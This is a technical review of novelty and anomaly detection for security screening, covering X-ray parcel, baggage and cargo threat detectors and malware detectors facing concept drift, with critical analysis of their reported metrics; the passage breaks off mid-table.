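The method resembles the Gaussian distance in the parcel example above but uses far more measurements. Griffin ran each X-ray through a network that had learned to classify objects in photographs. A late layer supplied 1,024 features that describe appearance, and the final layer supplied 4,315 raw scores, one for each category of photograph, which indicate what the objects might be. According to Akcay and Breckon, Griffin then modelled the distribution of normal parcels with a multivariate Gaussian.

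The network was bad at recognising what was in the parcels. Its most common label was "rule", as in a ruler, for both ordinary parcels and those containing a threat. It labelled only 1.2 percent of the threat images "automatic pistol". Griffin concluded that the appearance features carried over to X-rays better than the categories did. So a network can help to detect a gun without recognising it, as long as the gun changes the features in a way that is rare among ordinary parcels.

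An alarm from this system makes the odds that a parcel contains a firearm five times higher (0.90/0.18). That is useful, but the agency would have to re-examine 18% of ordinary parcels.

Scoring the whole image also becomes harder as the contents get more cluttered. If a network averages its features over the image, a weapon that covers 2 percent of the image contributes only 2 percent of the average. Ordinary suitcases could easily differ from one another by more than that.

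### Finding the object first

The alternative is to draw a box around each object and judge the objects separately. *Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection* (2019) split the job this way, with one network to isolate objects and another to classify them as anomalous or harmless. But this adds a way to fail, because the chance of catching a new threat is now

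P(alarm) = P(box around the threat) × P(alarm, given a box)

If the detector draws boxes around 1 percent of new threats, even a perfect novelty score can't catch more than 1 percent of them.

Ordinary detectors often miss new kinds of threat because they learn to classify regions of an image as "object" or "background", and anything without a label in the training images counts as background. A detector trained to find only knives and scissors therefore learns to ignore everything else in the bag.

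The open-world detector that Isaac-Medina and colleagues used avoids this choice. It predicts how well each possible box is centred on an object and how closely it fits, then ranks the boxes by the square root of the product of these two values. It learns to do this from labelled objects without having to treat unlabelled ones as background. The energy-based score trained with artificial outliers then rates the boxes for novelty.

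They tested their system on SIXray10, a set of baggage X-rays. The training set had 7,496 images without guns, containing 11,116 labelled knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors. The novelty test had 352 images containing 553 guns. They compared their system with three class-based novelty detectors and with PROB, an open-world detector from other researchers. All four use class labels such as "knife". They repeated the test on DBF6, a set from Durham University, with both firearms and firearm parts held out of training. The training objects were laptops, cameras and two kinds of knife, and the novelty test had 692 images, each with one firearm or part.

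| Detector | SIXray10, average recall | SIXray10, recall at 0.5 overlap | DBF6, average recall | DBF6, recall at 0.5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best class-based detector | 0.8% | – | 35.4% | – |
| PROB | 13.0% | 57.5% | 6.2% | 26.9% |
| Isaac-Medina and colleagues | 35.6% | 92.4% | 48.8% | 90.5% |

The two recall columns differ in how closely a box must match the gun. Overlap is the area shared by the system's box and the gun's labelled box, divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is off to one side by a third of its width has an overlap of 0.5. "Average recall" is the mean over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, so that box would count as a success at only one of them. The SIXray10 figures imply that recall averages about 29 percent at the nine stricter thresholds, so the system found most of the guns but drew loose boxes around them.

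The 92.4 percent figure is probably more relevant to screening, since an officer who opens the bag doesn't need an exact outline. But it is based on up to 100 boxes per image. With only one box per image, the best average recall falls to 12.1 percent, partly because many images contain more than one gun.

The unknown object was a gun in both datasets, but the class-based detectors failed almost completely on SIXray10 and did much better on DBF6. Isaac-Medina and colleagues observe that such detectors mainly find new objects that resemble the known ones. Perhaps a firearm looks more like one of the known objects in DBF6, which include cameras and laptops. PROB beat the class-based detectors on SIXray10 but lost to them on DBF6, so choosing between them based on one dataset would have led to the wrong choice for the other.

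The open-world system did worse than the best class-based detector on the known classes in SIXray10, with an average recall of about 55 percent compared with 65 percent. An agency would probably want to run it alongside its existing detector rather than as a replacement.

### Two percent of what?

Isaac-Medina and colleagues set their threshold to give false alarms on 5 percent of the known objects that the detector found. In SIXray10 those objects are knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors, which the test treats as ordinary because they were in the training data. The test doesn't measure how often the system would flag a harmless item such as a hairdryer. In the DBF6 test the system flagged tablets, which were missing from the training data. The researchers took this as a sign that it was working, but at an airport those would be false alarms.

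A false alarm rate per object can become a much higher rate per bag. If a bag has m harmless objects and each has an independent chance q of raising a false alarm, then

P(false alarm for the bag) = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If the false alarm rate per object, q, is 5 percent, a bag of 20 objects would set off a false alarm 64 percent of the time. Objects in a real bag aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but it would still be well above 5 percent.

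Gaus, Isaac-Medina and colleagues (2025) reported the result that looks best for parcel screening in *Semi-supervised Object-Wise Anomaly Detection for Firearm and Firearm Component Detection*. They combined an open-world detector with a separate anomaly detection network and applied it to post, using a UK government evaluation dataset and their own parcel scans. They reported recall of 77.76 percent, accuracy of 75.93 percent and a false positive rate of 1.98 percent.

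These numbers can't all describe the same set of items. Accuracy is the share of all items that the system gets right, so it is a weighted average of the recall (77.76 percent) and the share of harmless items that pass (100 − 1.98 = 98.02 percent). It should therefore lie between those two figures whatever the mix of threats and harmless items, but the reported accuracy is 75.93 percent. One of the figures must be based on something else, perhaps a different unit or a different dataset.

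If the 1.98 percent refers to parcels, the system has about a ninth of Griffin's false alarm rate but misses more firearms. If it refers to objects, a parcel with ten harmless objects would cause a false alarm about 18 percent of the time, the same as Griffin's rate. It isn't safe to call this progress until we know which it is, and the datasets also differ.

In *On the Impact of Object and Sub-component Level Segmentation Strategies*, Bhowmik, Gaus and colleagues looked for items concealed inside electronic devices that look like ordinary laptops. They cut the image of each device into small fragments and classified each fragment as anomalous or harmless. Their best network detected 98.2 percent of anomalies with 3.5 percent false positives, compared with 83.7 percent and 3.9 percent when it worked on whole devices. Smaller pieces seem to help for the same reason that boxes do, because they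 contain less ordinary material to obscure the strange part, but the false positive rate for fragments needs converting into a rate per device.

Bhowmik and colleagues trained their "supervised anomaly detection" method on labelled examples of anomalies, so it is a closed-set classifier with two classes, "anomaly" and "benign". The 98.2 percent therefore isn't evidence of how well it detects new kinds of threat. They say that comparing it with methods that learn only from harmless images would be unfair.

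### Looking for something by name

Open-vocabulary detectors search for items the user specifies, rather than for anything unusual. *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP* (2024) adapted CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, after finding that it did much worse on X-rays than on photographs. The paper tested the resulting detector, OVXD, on four new classes of item.

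For a broader test, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues drew boxes around objects in an existing collection of X-rays to make DET-COMPASS, which has 370 object categories in 1,928 images. Their system, RAXO, described earlier, replaces written names with X-ray images, or with recoloured photographs where no X-rays are available. They measured average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds objects, names them correctly and avoids drawing spurious boxes, so it is not a detection rate. The table shows how AP on DET-COMPASS changed with the share of categories for which RAXO had real X-rays, when RAXO was used with Grounding DINO, a detector trained on photographs.

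| Source of the category descriptions | AP |
|---|---|
| Names only, without RAXO | 13.4 |
| Recoloured photographs for every category | 14.0 |
| Real X-rays for 20% of categories | 20.5 |
| Real X-rays for 50% | 31.4 |
| Real X-rays for 80% | 41.0 |
| Real X-rays for every category | 47.9 |

When the agency had no X-rays of any category on the list, RAXO added only 0.6 points. Over all six datasets in the study, the gain was 1.6 points, from 10.2 to 11.8. So nearly all of the improvement comes from objects that somebody has already X-rayed.

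Even one real X-ray per category helps a lot. On another dataset, PIXray, it raised AP from 12.9 to 19.4, compared with 16.1 for recoloured photographs alone. Thirty X-rays per category raised it to 36.9. These results fit Balachandran's and suggest that customs agencies would gain a good deal from sharing scans of the first seizure of anything new.

RAXO with Grounding DINO had an AP of 43.5 at an overlap of 0.5 on the four classes used to test OVXD, compared with 21.0 for OVXD. Those classes (scissors, wrenches, batteries and pliers) were excluded from RAXO's X-ray examples. RAXO's AP ranged from 11.3 for batteries to 61.6 for wrenches. But when RAXO used the same underlying detector as OVXD, it scored 22.0, so most of the difference came from a better detector. *PRISM-X*, which trains on labelled X-rays of the classes it looks for, has an AP of 87.4 at the same overlap on SIXray. The datasets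 differ, but a gap that large is probably due to the labels.

None of these tests includes a threat missing from the user's list of categories. RAXO compares every region with each category on the list and with a description of the background, and removes regions that match the background best. It then takes the similarity to the closest category, subtracts the average similarity to the other categories, and discards the region if the difference is below 0.15. This last step raised AP on PIXray from 28.5 to 36.9 by removing doubtful boxes. But a box around an object that doesn't closely resemble anything on the list is also doubtful, and a novelty detector would have to keep it.

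A system that answers questions in plain language can have the same limitation. Velayudhan and colleagues built STING-BEE, an assistant that officers can ask about a baggage scan, and trained it on 30,044 of their scans. When they tested it on scans from other datasets, they listed the possible categories in the prompt and instructed it to answer only with those, so it worked as a closed-set classifier.

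The scanner was the main new element in those tests. STING-BEE scored 34.69 out of 100 on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and the next best model scored 18.45. When asked to locate threats, STING-BEE drew an accurate enough box 8.7 percent of the time when the required overlap was 0.5, and 21.5 percent of the time when it was 0.25. Conventional detectors with the same training did so between 1.3 and 4.4 percent of the time at 0.5, on threat categories that the datasets shared. A known threat scanned by an unfamiliar machine can evidently be as hard to detect as a new threat.

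In one example from Velayudhan and colleagues, STING-BEE found a battery in a bag but missed the explosive. They argue that, in practice, any flagged threat would lead to an inspection. That is fair for this bag, but it only works when the missed threat is packed with something the system flags.

Liu, Di and colleagues (2024) come closer to combining the two approaches in *Towards to Human Intention*. Their detector learns each known prohibited item from a few examples and also has an output for unknown objects. One component proposes regions that may contain an unknown object, without using labels for such objects, and another separates those regions from the background. They report that it outperformed other methods on SIXray. A system like this doesn't need a label for the new object, but it still has to determine which of the many unlisted things in a suitcase should trigger an alarm.

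### Containers and trucks

Cargo is harder in some ways, because a container holds far more than a suitcase, the objects in it overlap in a flat X-ray, and there are fewer labelled images to work with. Early research on anomalies started with the easier problem of telling empty containers from non-empty ones. Akcay and Breckon describe a system, tested on this task, that used a classifier to label images as anomalous or benign based on features from an autoencoder. A follow-up described small patches of cargo images by their brightness and by features from a network trained on photographs, then modelled normal patches with a set of randomly built decision trees. It achieved an AUROC of 0.64.

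More recent results are better but still modest. In *Enhancing GANomaly-Based Anomaly Detection for X-Ray Cargo Inspection*, Alotaibi and Nasrabadi (2026) trained GANomaly, the image-rebuilding system described earlier, on 40,000 normal patches from the CargoX dataset and tested it on 12,000 normal and 11,264 anomalous patches. Unmodified, it had an AUROC of 0.718. They then trained it to match the original patch's shapes and structures, as represented by the features of a network trained on photographs, instead of its individual pixels. Features from the middle of that network raised the AUROC to 0.755. Using features from an earlier layer or combining several layers didn't help.

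Even the best of these figures is for patches that the researchers centred on the largest anomaly in each image, using its known outline. A working system would have to search the whole container, so it would have many more chances to raise a false alarm, and its patches might not be centred on the threat. The anomalies are also artificial, according to McEldowney, who used the same dataset. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi found that the system had trouble with low-contrast anomalies and with normal cargo with a complicated structure.

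Tufts Now (2025) reports a much higher accuracy, 98 percent, for a network trained by researchers at Tufts University. They inserted artificial three-dimensional objects into images of cargo such as tyres and wine bottles, and trained the network to distinguish the altered images from the normal ones. The first objects were simple shapes, including cylinders, and later ones resembled coin purses, animal tusks and jugs. Bipin Gaikwad, one of the researchers, told the telecoms company Orange that the network could also locate anomalies it had not encountered in training.

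This is the same idea as training on stand-ins for the unknown, with the advantage that the researchers can make as many as they like. But the accuracy doesn't show how many threats the system missed. If 2 percent of the images contained an anomaly, a program that called every image normal would also be 98 percent accurate. The two accounts also differ on the data. Orange mentions tests on both real and synthetic datasets, while Tufts Now describes the study as simulated and quotes Eric Miller, another of the researchers, as saying that the model would need validation on real materials. One person supplied the computer models for the truck, the cargo and the anomalies, so a new shape in the test may have been less new than a real smuggled object would be. According to Tufts Now, people would review whatever the model flagged.

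Bueno Rodriguez, Hrytsiuk and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulation to Real Scans*, tested what happens when the ordinary cargo changes. Their scanner uses muons rather than X-rays. Cosmic rays produce these particles in the upper atmosphere, and the scanner measures how much the cargo deflects them. Dense materials made of heavy elements deflect them most. The researchers trained a network to rebuild simulated scans of harmless cargo, using 147 scenes with one large liquid container, then tested it on scenes with handguns hidden in the cargo.

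Scoring each scan by the average error in its pixels gave an AUROC of 0.983. With two liquid containers side by side, the AUROC fell to 0.379, meaning that scans with a gun tended to score as more ordinary than scans without one. The change in cargo altered the background level of error, which outweighed the error in the few pixels that the gun affected. The guns were the same kind of threat as before, so better concealment did not cause the drop.

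They dealt with this by looking for errors concentrated in one place. Their homogeneity index divides the map of errors into n square cells and compares the errors in each cell with those in the whole map:

HI = Σᵢ √[(1/n) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ)²]

Here pᵢ is the share of all pixels whose error falls in range i, and pᵢⱼ is the same share within cell j. Evenly spread noise gives every cell roughly the same mix of errors, so the index is near zero. A compact object makes a few cells different from the rest, which raises the index. The AUROC with this score fell from 0.898 to 0.743 when the layout changed. This score was worse than the pixel score on familiar cargo but much better on unfamiliar cargo. A model trained on the two-container layout did hardly any better, at 0.750.

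The two-container test had only 7 harmless scenes and 20 with guns, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger test. Bueno Rodriguez and colleagues also ran the system on real scans, and report that it detected and correctly located the guns. But every real scan contained guns, so nobody knows what the system's false alarm rate would be at a port.

Detectors built to find one specific object in cargo do much better than any of these. Griffin reports on one that found all the cars hidden in containers, with a false alarm in 1 container in 450 (about 0.2 percent). Another found 95 percent of firearms placed at random in containers, with a false alarm in 1 container in 120 (about 0.8 percent). The parcel anomaly detector's false alarm rate was 18 percent. Parcels and containers aren't directly comparable, but one would expect fewer false alarms from a detector built to find only cars,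 because it doesn't flag other unusual objects, including other kinds of threat.

### Comparing cargo with its declaration

A container usually comes with a shipping manifest that lists its contents. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016) describes operators searching X-ray images for anomalies or for discrepancies with the manifest. The review *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) cites a method for checking manifests against X-rays automatically.

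This means the detector estimates how common a scan x is among containers with the same declared contents, p(x | declared contents), instead of among all containers, p(x). Suppose 30 percent of all containers hold a large block of dense metal, but only 1 in 1,000 containers declared as lemons does. A detector that flags the rarest 5 percent of measurements would pass the metal if it ignored the declaration and flag it if it used the declaration. In terms of the earlier parcel example, the declaration can move a threat from the middle of the ordinary cluster to well outside it.

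Griffin suggests going further and comparing similar shipments with each other, to see why one pallet of lemons looks different from another. This could catch anomalies even when the declaration is too vague to establish what the scan should look like. Griffin also suggests comparing luggage with its owner, since a bag might be unusual for a business traveller in particular. Griffin gives no detection rates for either proposal. Gaikwad similarly describes the Tufts system as finding anomalies relative to the expected cargo.

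A mismatch between a container's contents and what its owner declared is also easier to act on than a high novelty score. The mismatch is a customs problem even if the goods are harmless, whereas a container that is merely unusual may be legal. Checking for mismatches therefore avoids some of the difficulty of telling unusual from dangerous.

However, the comparison depends on accurate and specific declarations. Importers make honest mistakes, and some descriptions cover so many goods that almost any image would fit. Splitting the data by declared contents also leaves fewer normal scans for each category, so the agency needs more scans to set a reliable threshold for lemons than for cargo in general. Smugglers also have some choice over what to declare, which makes the method vulnerable to evasion.

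### What can a firearm stand in for?

Firearms are a sensible first test because they matter to screeners, researchers have plenty of images of them, and an anomaly detector that can't find a gun is unlikely to find anything subtler. The results above show that detectors can flag most guns without labelled X-rays of guns, at least on some datasets and with some false alarms.

A detection rate for handguns can't be carried over to threats that don't look like typical guns. Most firearms contain metal parts with distinctive shapes, which stand out against clothes and paper. Velayudhan and colleagues note that 3D-printed guns have only faint outlines in X-rays, and that explosive devices have no standard shape and may be spread through a bag. The open-world method depends on drawing a box around an object, and it isn't obvious where the box should go when the threat is several ordinary-looking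 components.

The guns may not have been entirely new to the systems either. Griffin's network, which was trained on photographs, had a category for automatic pistols. It rarely applied that label to the X-rays, but its training could still have given it features that respond to pistols. Isaac-Medina and colleagues also started from a network trained on photographs, and leaving firearms out of the X-ray data does not remove them from that earlier training. Such training would not help in the same way with a threat that nobody has ever photographed.

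Another problem is that the threat images were "staged", as Griffin puts it, while the ordinary parcels came from the stream of commerce. If staged parcels differ from real ones in their boxes, filling or scanner settings, an anomaly detector can respond to those differences instead of the gun. Scanning staged parcels without guns would show whether this happens, and the false alarm rate on them would be at least as informative as the rate on ordinary parcels.

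Researchers also know what the "unknown" is while they are developing the system. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried different numbers of artificial object categories, judged them partly by how well the system found the held-out objects, and found that the best number varied between datasets. An agency can't tune its detector on a threat it has never encountered. The field as a whole has a similar problem because it relies on a few public datasets, as Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues point out in *Seeing Through the Data*. After several years of papers that hold out the guns in SIXray, researchers will tend to keep methods that happen to suit those guns.

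A better held-out-class test would leave out knives, batteries, liquids and explosives one at a time, and report the worst result along with the average. It would also fix all settings before anyone looked at the missing class, and count false alarms per bag on ordinary traffic.

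## How well does this work on malware?

Malware researchers can date their evidence better than researchers who work with X-rays. VirusTotal records when somebody first uploaded a file, so researchers can run time-split tests, which train a detector on older files and test it on newer ones. They can also rescan files later to correct the labels, which isn't possible with a suitcase that has left the airport.

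The dates are still approximate, since an upload date shows only that a file existed by then. Windows programs also carry a build timestamp, but Kalný and colleagues discarded about 10 percent of the files they took from the EMBER2024 dataset because the two dates were inconsistent. Some files had build timestamps later than their upload dates.

In practice, the boundaries between malware families depend on names, although families are meant to group programs with common code or origin. Joyce and colleagues used software that combines the names different antivirus products give to a file, and found 6,787 families in EMBER2024. Twelve of them account for 34 percent of the malicious files, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. A "new family" in these tests is therefore a new name, and the programs behind it may reuse a lot of old code.

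Papers on new malware often fail to distinguish three outcomes: classifying a file from a new family as malicious, recognising that the family is new, and noticing that the detector has become outdated. Any of them can happen without the others. A product can block new ransomware because it resembles old ransomware, without recognising that the family is new. A novelty detector can flag a file as unlike any known family without determining whether it is harmful. A detector can become outdated because legitimate apps change, even if malware stays the same.

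### Twelve weeks after training

For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected 50,500 files a week from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, half malicious and half benign. The files come in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The training set has 2,626,000 files, and the test set, from the last 12 weeks, has 606,000. The researchers removed near-duplicates within each week but not between weeks, so the test set probably contains some files very similar to ones in the training set, as real traffic does.

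The benchmark classifier examines files without running them. Software reduces each file to a list of up to 2,568 numbers that describe things like its size, text and imported code. LightGBM, a program that builds a long series of decision trees, turns those numbers into a malware score. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the classifier detected 94.48 percent of the malicious files in the test set.

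The researchers then kept the 303,000 benign test files and replaced the malicious ones, first with the files that every antivirus product had initially missed, then with the files from the 75 families that are new in the test period.

| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all files in the test | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
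| Initially missed by every product | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

PR AUC summarises how precision, the share of alarms that are correct, changes as a lower threshold raises the detection rate. A perfect classifier scores 1. Unlike AUROC, PR AUC depends heavily on the share of files that are malicious, so the first row of the table is hard to compare with the others.

For example, at the threshold that gives a 1 percent false alarm rate, the classifier raises about 286,000 correct alarms and 3,030 false ones on the ordinary test set, for a precision of 99 percent. If the new families were just as easy to detect, it would catch about 2,560 of their files with the same 3,030 false alarms, and precision would be 46 percent. So PR AUC could fall even if new families were no harder to detect than old ones. Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on novel families. That is probably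 right, but these scores can't show by how much. A detection rate for the new families at a fixed false alarm rate would be more useful.

The gap between the new families and the initially missed files is more convincing. The detector's score on the missed files is much lower, even though they make up more than twice as large a share of their test as the new families do of theirs, which should raise it. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix of malicious and benign files, is 0.954 for the missed files and 0.997 for the ordinary test set. This means a random benign file gets a higher malware score than a random malicious one in 4.6 percent of pairs in the missed-file test, compared with 0.3 percent in the ordinary one.

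The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the files. They picked the new families by name, and a family with a new name can share code and tools with older ones. They picked the missed files for their difficulty, since each had got past about 70 products, many of which presumably rely on evidence similar to what the benchmark classifier uses. Age doesn't explain the difference, because the missed files come from all 64 weeks, including the year that supplied the training data. A held-out-class test in baggage screening resembles the test on new families, so it may be a poor predictor of how well a system detects the threats that get through in practice.

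Performance on ordinary files didn't predict performance on initially missed files either. On ordinary Android apps, a classifier trained only on Android apps had a PR AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.974 for one trained on all formats. On the initially missed apps, the Android-only classifier scored 0.24 and the all-format classifier scored 0.76.

Joyce and colleagues also trained a classifier to assign each malicious file to one of 2,358 families, and it was right 68 percent of the time. It can only choose from those families, so it misnames every file from the 75 new families, even if the malware detector has correctly blocked the file.

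### Recognising a new family

Transcend, published in 2017, addresses this by checking a file against each class separately, as Kalný and colleagues describe. It starts with a measure of how strange a file is for a given class, which can come from almost any classifier. Roughly, it then computes

p_c(x) = (known files in class c that are at least as strange as x) / (known files in class c)

Suppose a new file is compared with 1,000 known benign files and 1,000 known malicious ones. Only 8 of the benign files fit their class as poorly as the new file would, and only 3 of the malicious files fit theirs as poorly. The new file's p-values are therefore 0.008 for benign and 0.003 for malicious. If a classifier forced these to sum to one, it would report a 73 percent probability that the file is benign. Transcend keeps them separate, which shows that the file fits neither class, so an analyst can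 label it. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) gave the method a formal basis and reduced the computation it needs.

CADE (2021) learns to measure how unusual a file is. It trains an autoencoder with a contrastive loss, an extra term that pulls files of the same class together in the compressed space and pushes different classes apart. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) explains how CADE scores a new file. It measures the file's distance from the centre of a class and takes the difference between that distance and the median for the class's training files. It then divides the difference by a scaling term that allows for more variation in a loose class than in a tight one. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) adds labelled behaviours to the training, so that the compressed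 space also reflects what the malware does.

A single centre works badly if a family has several distinct branches, because the centre may fall in the empty space between them. *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025) therefore splits families into clusters. Splitting one Android family in two reduced the average distance between a file and its centre by 26 percent.

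The same researchers developed the idea further for Windows malware. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, train a network to reduce each file to 32 numbers, using three files at a time: an anchor a, a file p from the same family and a file n from another. The loss is

L = max{0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α}

where D is the squared distance between two files and α is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the file from the other family is farther from the anchor than its relative is, by at least α. A clustering program then finds the dense groups within each family, leaves out stragglers, and sets a distance limit for each group based on its own members. FARM assigns a new file to the nearest group if it is within that group's limit and flags it otherwise.

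FARM was trained on eight malware families and tested on 500 files from each of eight others. It flagged 84 percent of the test files, including all but one of the 500 from the ransomware family WannaCry. But it flagged only 20 percent of the files from the vobfus family, compared with 93 percent across the other seven.

Vobfus often installs two other kinds of malware, fareit and zbot, and both were in the training set. To test whether this was the cause, Guldemir and colleagues retrained the network without fareit, without zbot, and without both. Vobfus formed a separate cluster only when both were missing. They showed this in plots and gave no new detection rates, but the result supports their explanation.

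Vobfus was hidden among other malware, so missing it is less serious than missing the parcel at (1, 0.5), which was hidden among harmless parcels. A product that mistakes Vobfus for fareit will still block it, but analysts may not learn that a new family exists.

FARM doesn't determine whether a file is malicious. Guldemir and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that they assume every input is malware, and the FARM experiments also use only malware. A harmless program could easily lie outside all the malware clusters and be flagged as a new family. The FARM experiments also exclude packed files, so the 84 percent figure doesn't cover packing, a common way to conceal malware.

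A flag doesn't always mean that a family is new, either. When Guldemir and colleagues tested newer versions of the eight known families, FARM flagged 32 percent of them. The flags still helped identify unreliable classifications, since the nearest family was wrong for 46 percent of the flagged files, compared with 6 percent of the others.

In their comparison, CADE flagged 96 percent of files from new families and FARM flagged 84 percent. But only 64 percent of CADE's flags were correct, compared with 84 percent of FARM's. They prefer FARM because its overall F1 score is higher, 0.83 against 0.77. That difference isn't large given how much results vary between families, and a company with plenty of analysts might reasonably prefer CADE.

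FARM can also learn a family it has flagged. Once at least ten flagged files form a dense group, their average becomes the centre of a new cluster, and similar files can join it without retraining the network. With a few labelled examples, this gave an average F1 of 0.85 on the unseen families, and full retraining raised it to 0.94. But FARM builds new clusters only from files it has flagged, so it would not use most vobfus files.

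### Twelve years of Android apps

Twelve weeks gives malware little time to change, but in *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. Their dataset contains 858,859 apps, none from 2015. For each app they had features from its code and requested permissions, a record of its behaviour in a sandbox, and a graph of its function calls. They dropped any app that lacked one of these, which may have removed some of the malware that is hardest to analyse.

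These are the results for LightGBM using code and permissions:

| Test years | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6 | 98.4 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3 | 82.3 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7 | 84.0 |

Combining different kinds of features raised the F1 for 2018–2025 to 47.9, but did nothing for 2016–2017.

The F1 scores for the latest years probably exaggerate the decline. In 2014, 32 percent of the apps were malicious, but in 2024 only 1.4 percent were (760 of 55,629). A detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate in both years would have an F1 of 90 in 2014 and 33 in 2024 without having aged. The smaller share of malware can't explain the collapse in 2016 and 2017, however, when 44 and 29 percent of the apps were malicious. The drop in AUROC also points to real ageing.

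Some of the ageing may come from changes in harmless software. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of benign apps had changed more since 2013 than those of malware, especially in the function graphs, probably because Android and its development tools changed. But an earlier study by Chow and colleagues, summarised by Kalný and colleagues, found that benign apps had very little effect on a classifier's performance over time. Both findings could be right, since a feature can change a great deal without affecting the classifier's decisions.

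### What retraining recovers

Kamol and colleagues also tested a method by Chen, Ding and Wagner that selects a limited number of apps each month for labelling and then retrains the detector. The table shows F1 scores for detection using code and permissions.

| Labels per month | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LightGBM) | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 89.4 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
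| 100 | 91.7 | 82.6 | 67.2 |
| 200 | 93.7 | 86.2 | 70.1 |
| 400 | 95.9 | 87.0 | 70.5 |

Fifty labels a month seem to recover a large part of the loss, though the comparison is rough because the row without labels uses a different classifier. Going from 200 to 400 labels a month adds almost nothing in the later years. More labels alone evidently won't bring the detector back to its 2014 performance.

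Results depend heavily on which apps get labels and how the detector uses them. With 400 labels a month, CADE scored 20.6 for 2018–2025, below the LightGBM model that was never updated. CADE was designed to recognise files that don't fit the training data, but doing that well apparently doesn't guarantee better malware detection after retraining.

Keeping old examples in the training data also matters. In another experiment, Kamol and colleagues updated a detector once a year. Its average F1 after the 2025 update was 31.8 when they trained it only on each new year's apps, 74.6 when they kept some older apps in the training data, and 91.4 when they retrained it on everything since 2013. The last figure suggests that the features still contain enough information to separate malware from harmless apps, and that the frozen detector failed because its training data were out of date. The comparison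 also shows that it is risky to focus an update on the newest threats, since malware authors can go back to old ones.

### Knowing when to retrain

Retraining takes computing time and analysts' labels, so a company would like to do it only when necessary. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested retraining triggers that monitor the files and don't need labels.

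Their best trigger learns a boundary around one batch of 50 files and computes the ratio of files outside it to files inside. It then applies the same boundary to the next batch. If the ratio changes by more than a set amount, the system retrains the classifier and draws a new boundary. The table gives average results for a neural network.

| Retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% |
| When the trigger fires | 94.9% |
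| After every batch | 96.7% |

The trigger recovered 87 percent of the possible gain with about 65 percent fewer retrainings, but on an easier task than malware detection. Each classifier only had to tell one malware family from another, and it received the correct labels for 30 files in a batch before being tested on the other 20. The researchers also used the test files to choose the classifiers' settings, which they say gives an upper bound on performance.

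The experiment also doesn't compare the trigger with retraining after every third batch, which would take about as much work. If retraining usually helps, a trigger that fired at random might also produce much of the gain.

Such triggers may not fire at the right time. On EMBER2024, Kalný and colleagues trained a small decision tree on each two-month period, measured how much its rules changed from one period to the next, and checked whether these changes predicted changes in accuracy. When the task was to separate one malware family from benign files, one measure had a correlation with the next period's accuracy change of 0.8 for the wacatac family and −0.85 for the cosmu family. A rise in this measure would therefore predict opposite shifts in accuracy for the two families. Some of this could be chance, because there were only a few periods to compare.

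Results were more consistent when the task was to tell two families apart, as in the experiment by Berruz Chungata and colleagues. The best measure's correlation with changes in accuracy averaged 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the share of files rejected by a version of Transcend. Both correlations are modest, but each measure worked well on some pairs where the other did badly, so a company might benefit from using both.

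Disagreement between detectors could be another warning sign. Kamol and colleagues trained three classifiers on 2013 apps, each using a different kind of feature, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. This measure doesn't require knowing which apps are malicious, though the researchers used it to study ageing, not to trigger retraining.

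Even a good trigger would be a poor way to discover a single new family, because it responds to changes across a whole batch. A family as small as most of the new ones in EMBER2024 could appear and disappear without setting it off.

### Detectors built on language models

A detector might stay accurate for longer if it judged an app's purpose instead of matching details of its code. *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) tested this using general-purpose language models with no special training on malware. The system runs an app in an Android emulator for two minutes while software taps through its screens. It records screenshots, the sequence of screens and buttons, and the app's calls to the operating system. One language-model agent analyses each kind of evidence, and another combines their reports into a verdict. For example, sending a text message might be normal for a messaging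 app but suspicious just after a misleading prompt.

Zeng and colleagues compared Moirae with older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. On apps from 2017 to 2021, Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent, and was about 90.7 percent in 2021. The accuracy of CL-Malware, the strongest older detector overall, fell from 92.5 percent in 2017 to 61.5 percent in 2021.

Moirae's recall, the share of malware it detects, fell to about 77 percent on the 2021 apps, even though its accuracy was around 90 percent. The researchers attribute this to malicious behaviour that appears only under certain conditions and may not occur during the two-minute recording. A better language model wouldn't help when the behaviour isn't recorded.

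The accuracies for the whole period also come from different mixes of apps. If a is the accuracy, r the recall and p the precision, the share of malicious apps in a test must be

(1 − a) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p]

For Moirae, the reported figures are a = 89.2, r = 83.1 and p = 76.5 percent, which imply that about 25 percent of its test apps were malicious. The figures for CL-Malware imply about 50 percent. Detection and false alarm rates don't depend on the mix, and they give a different picture:

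| Detector, 2017–2021 apps | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
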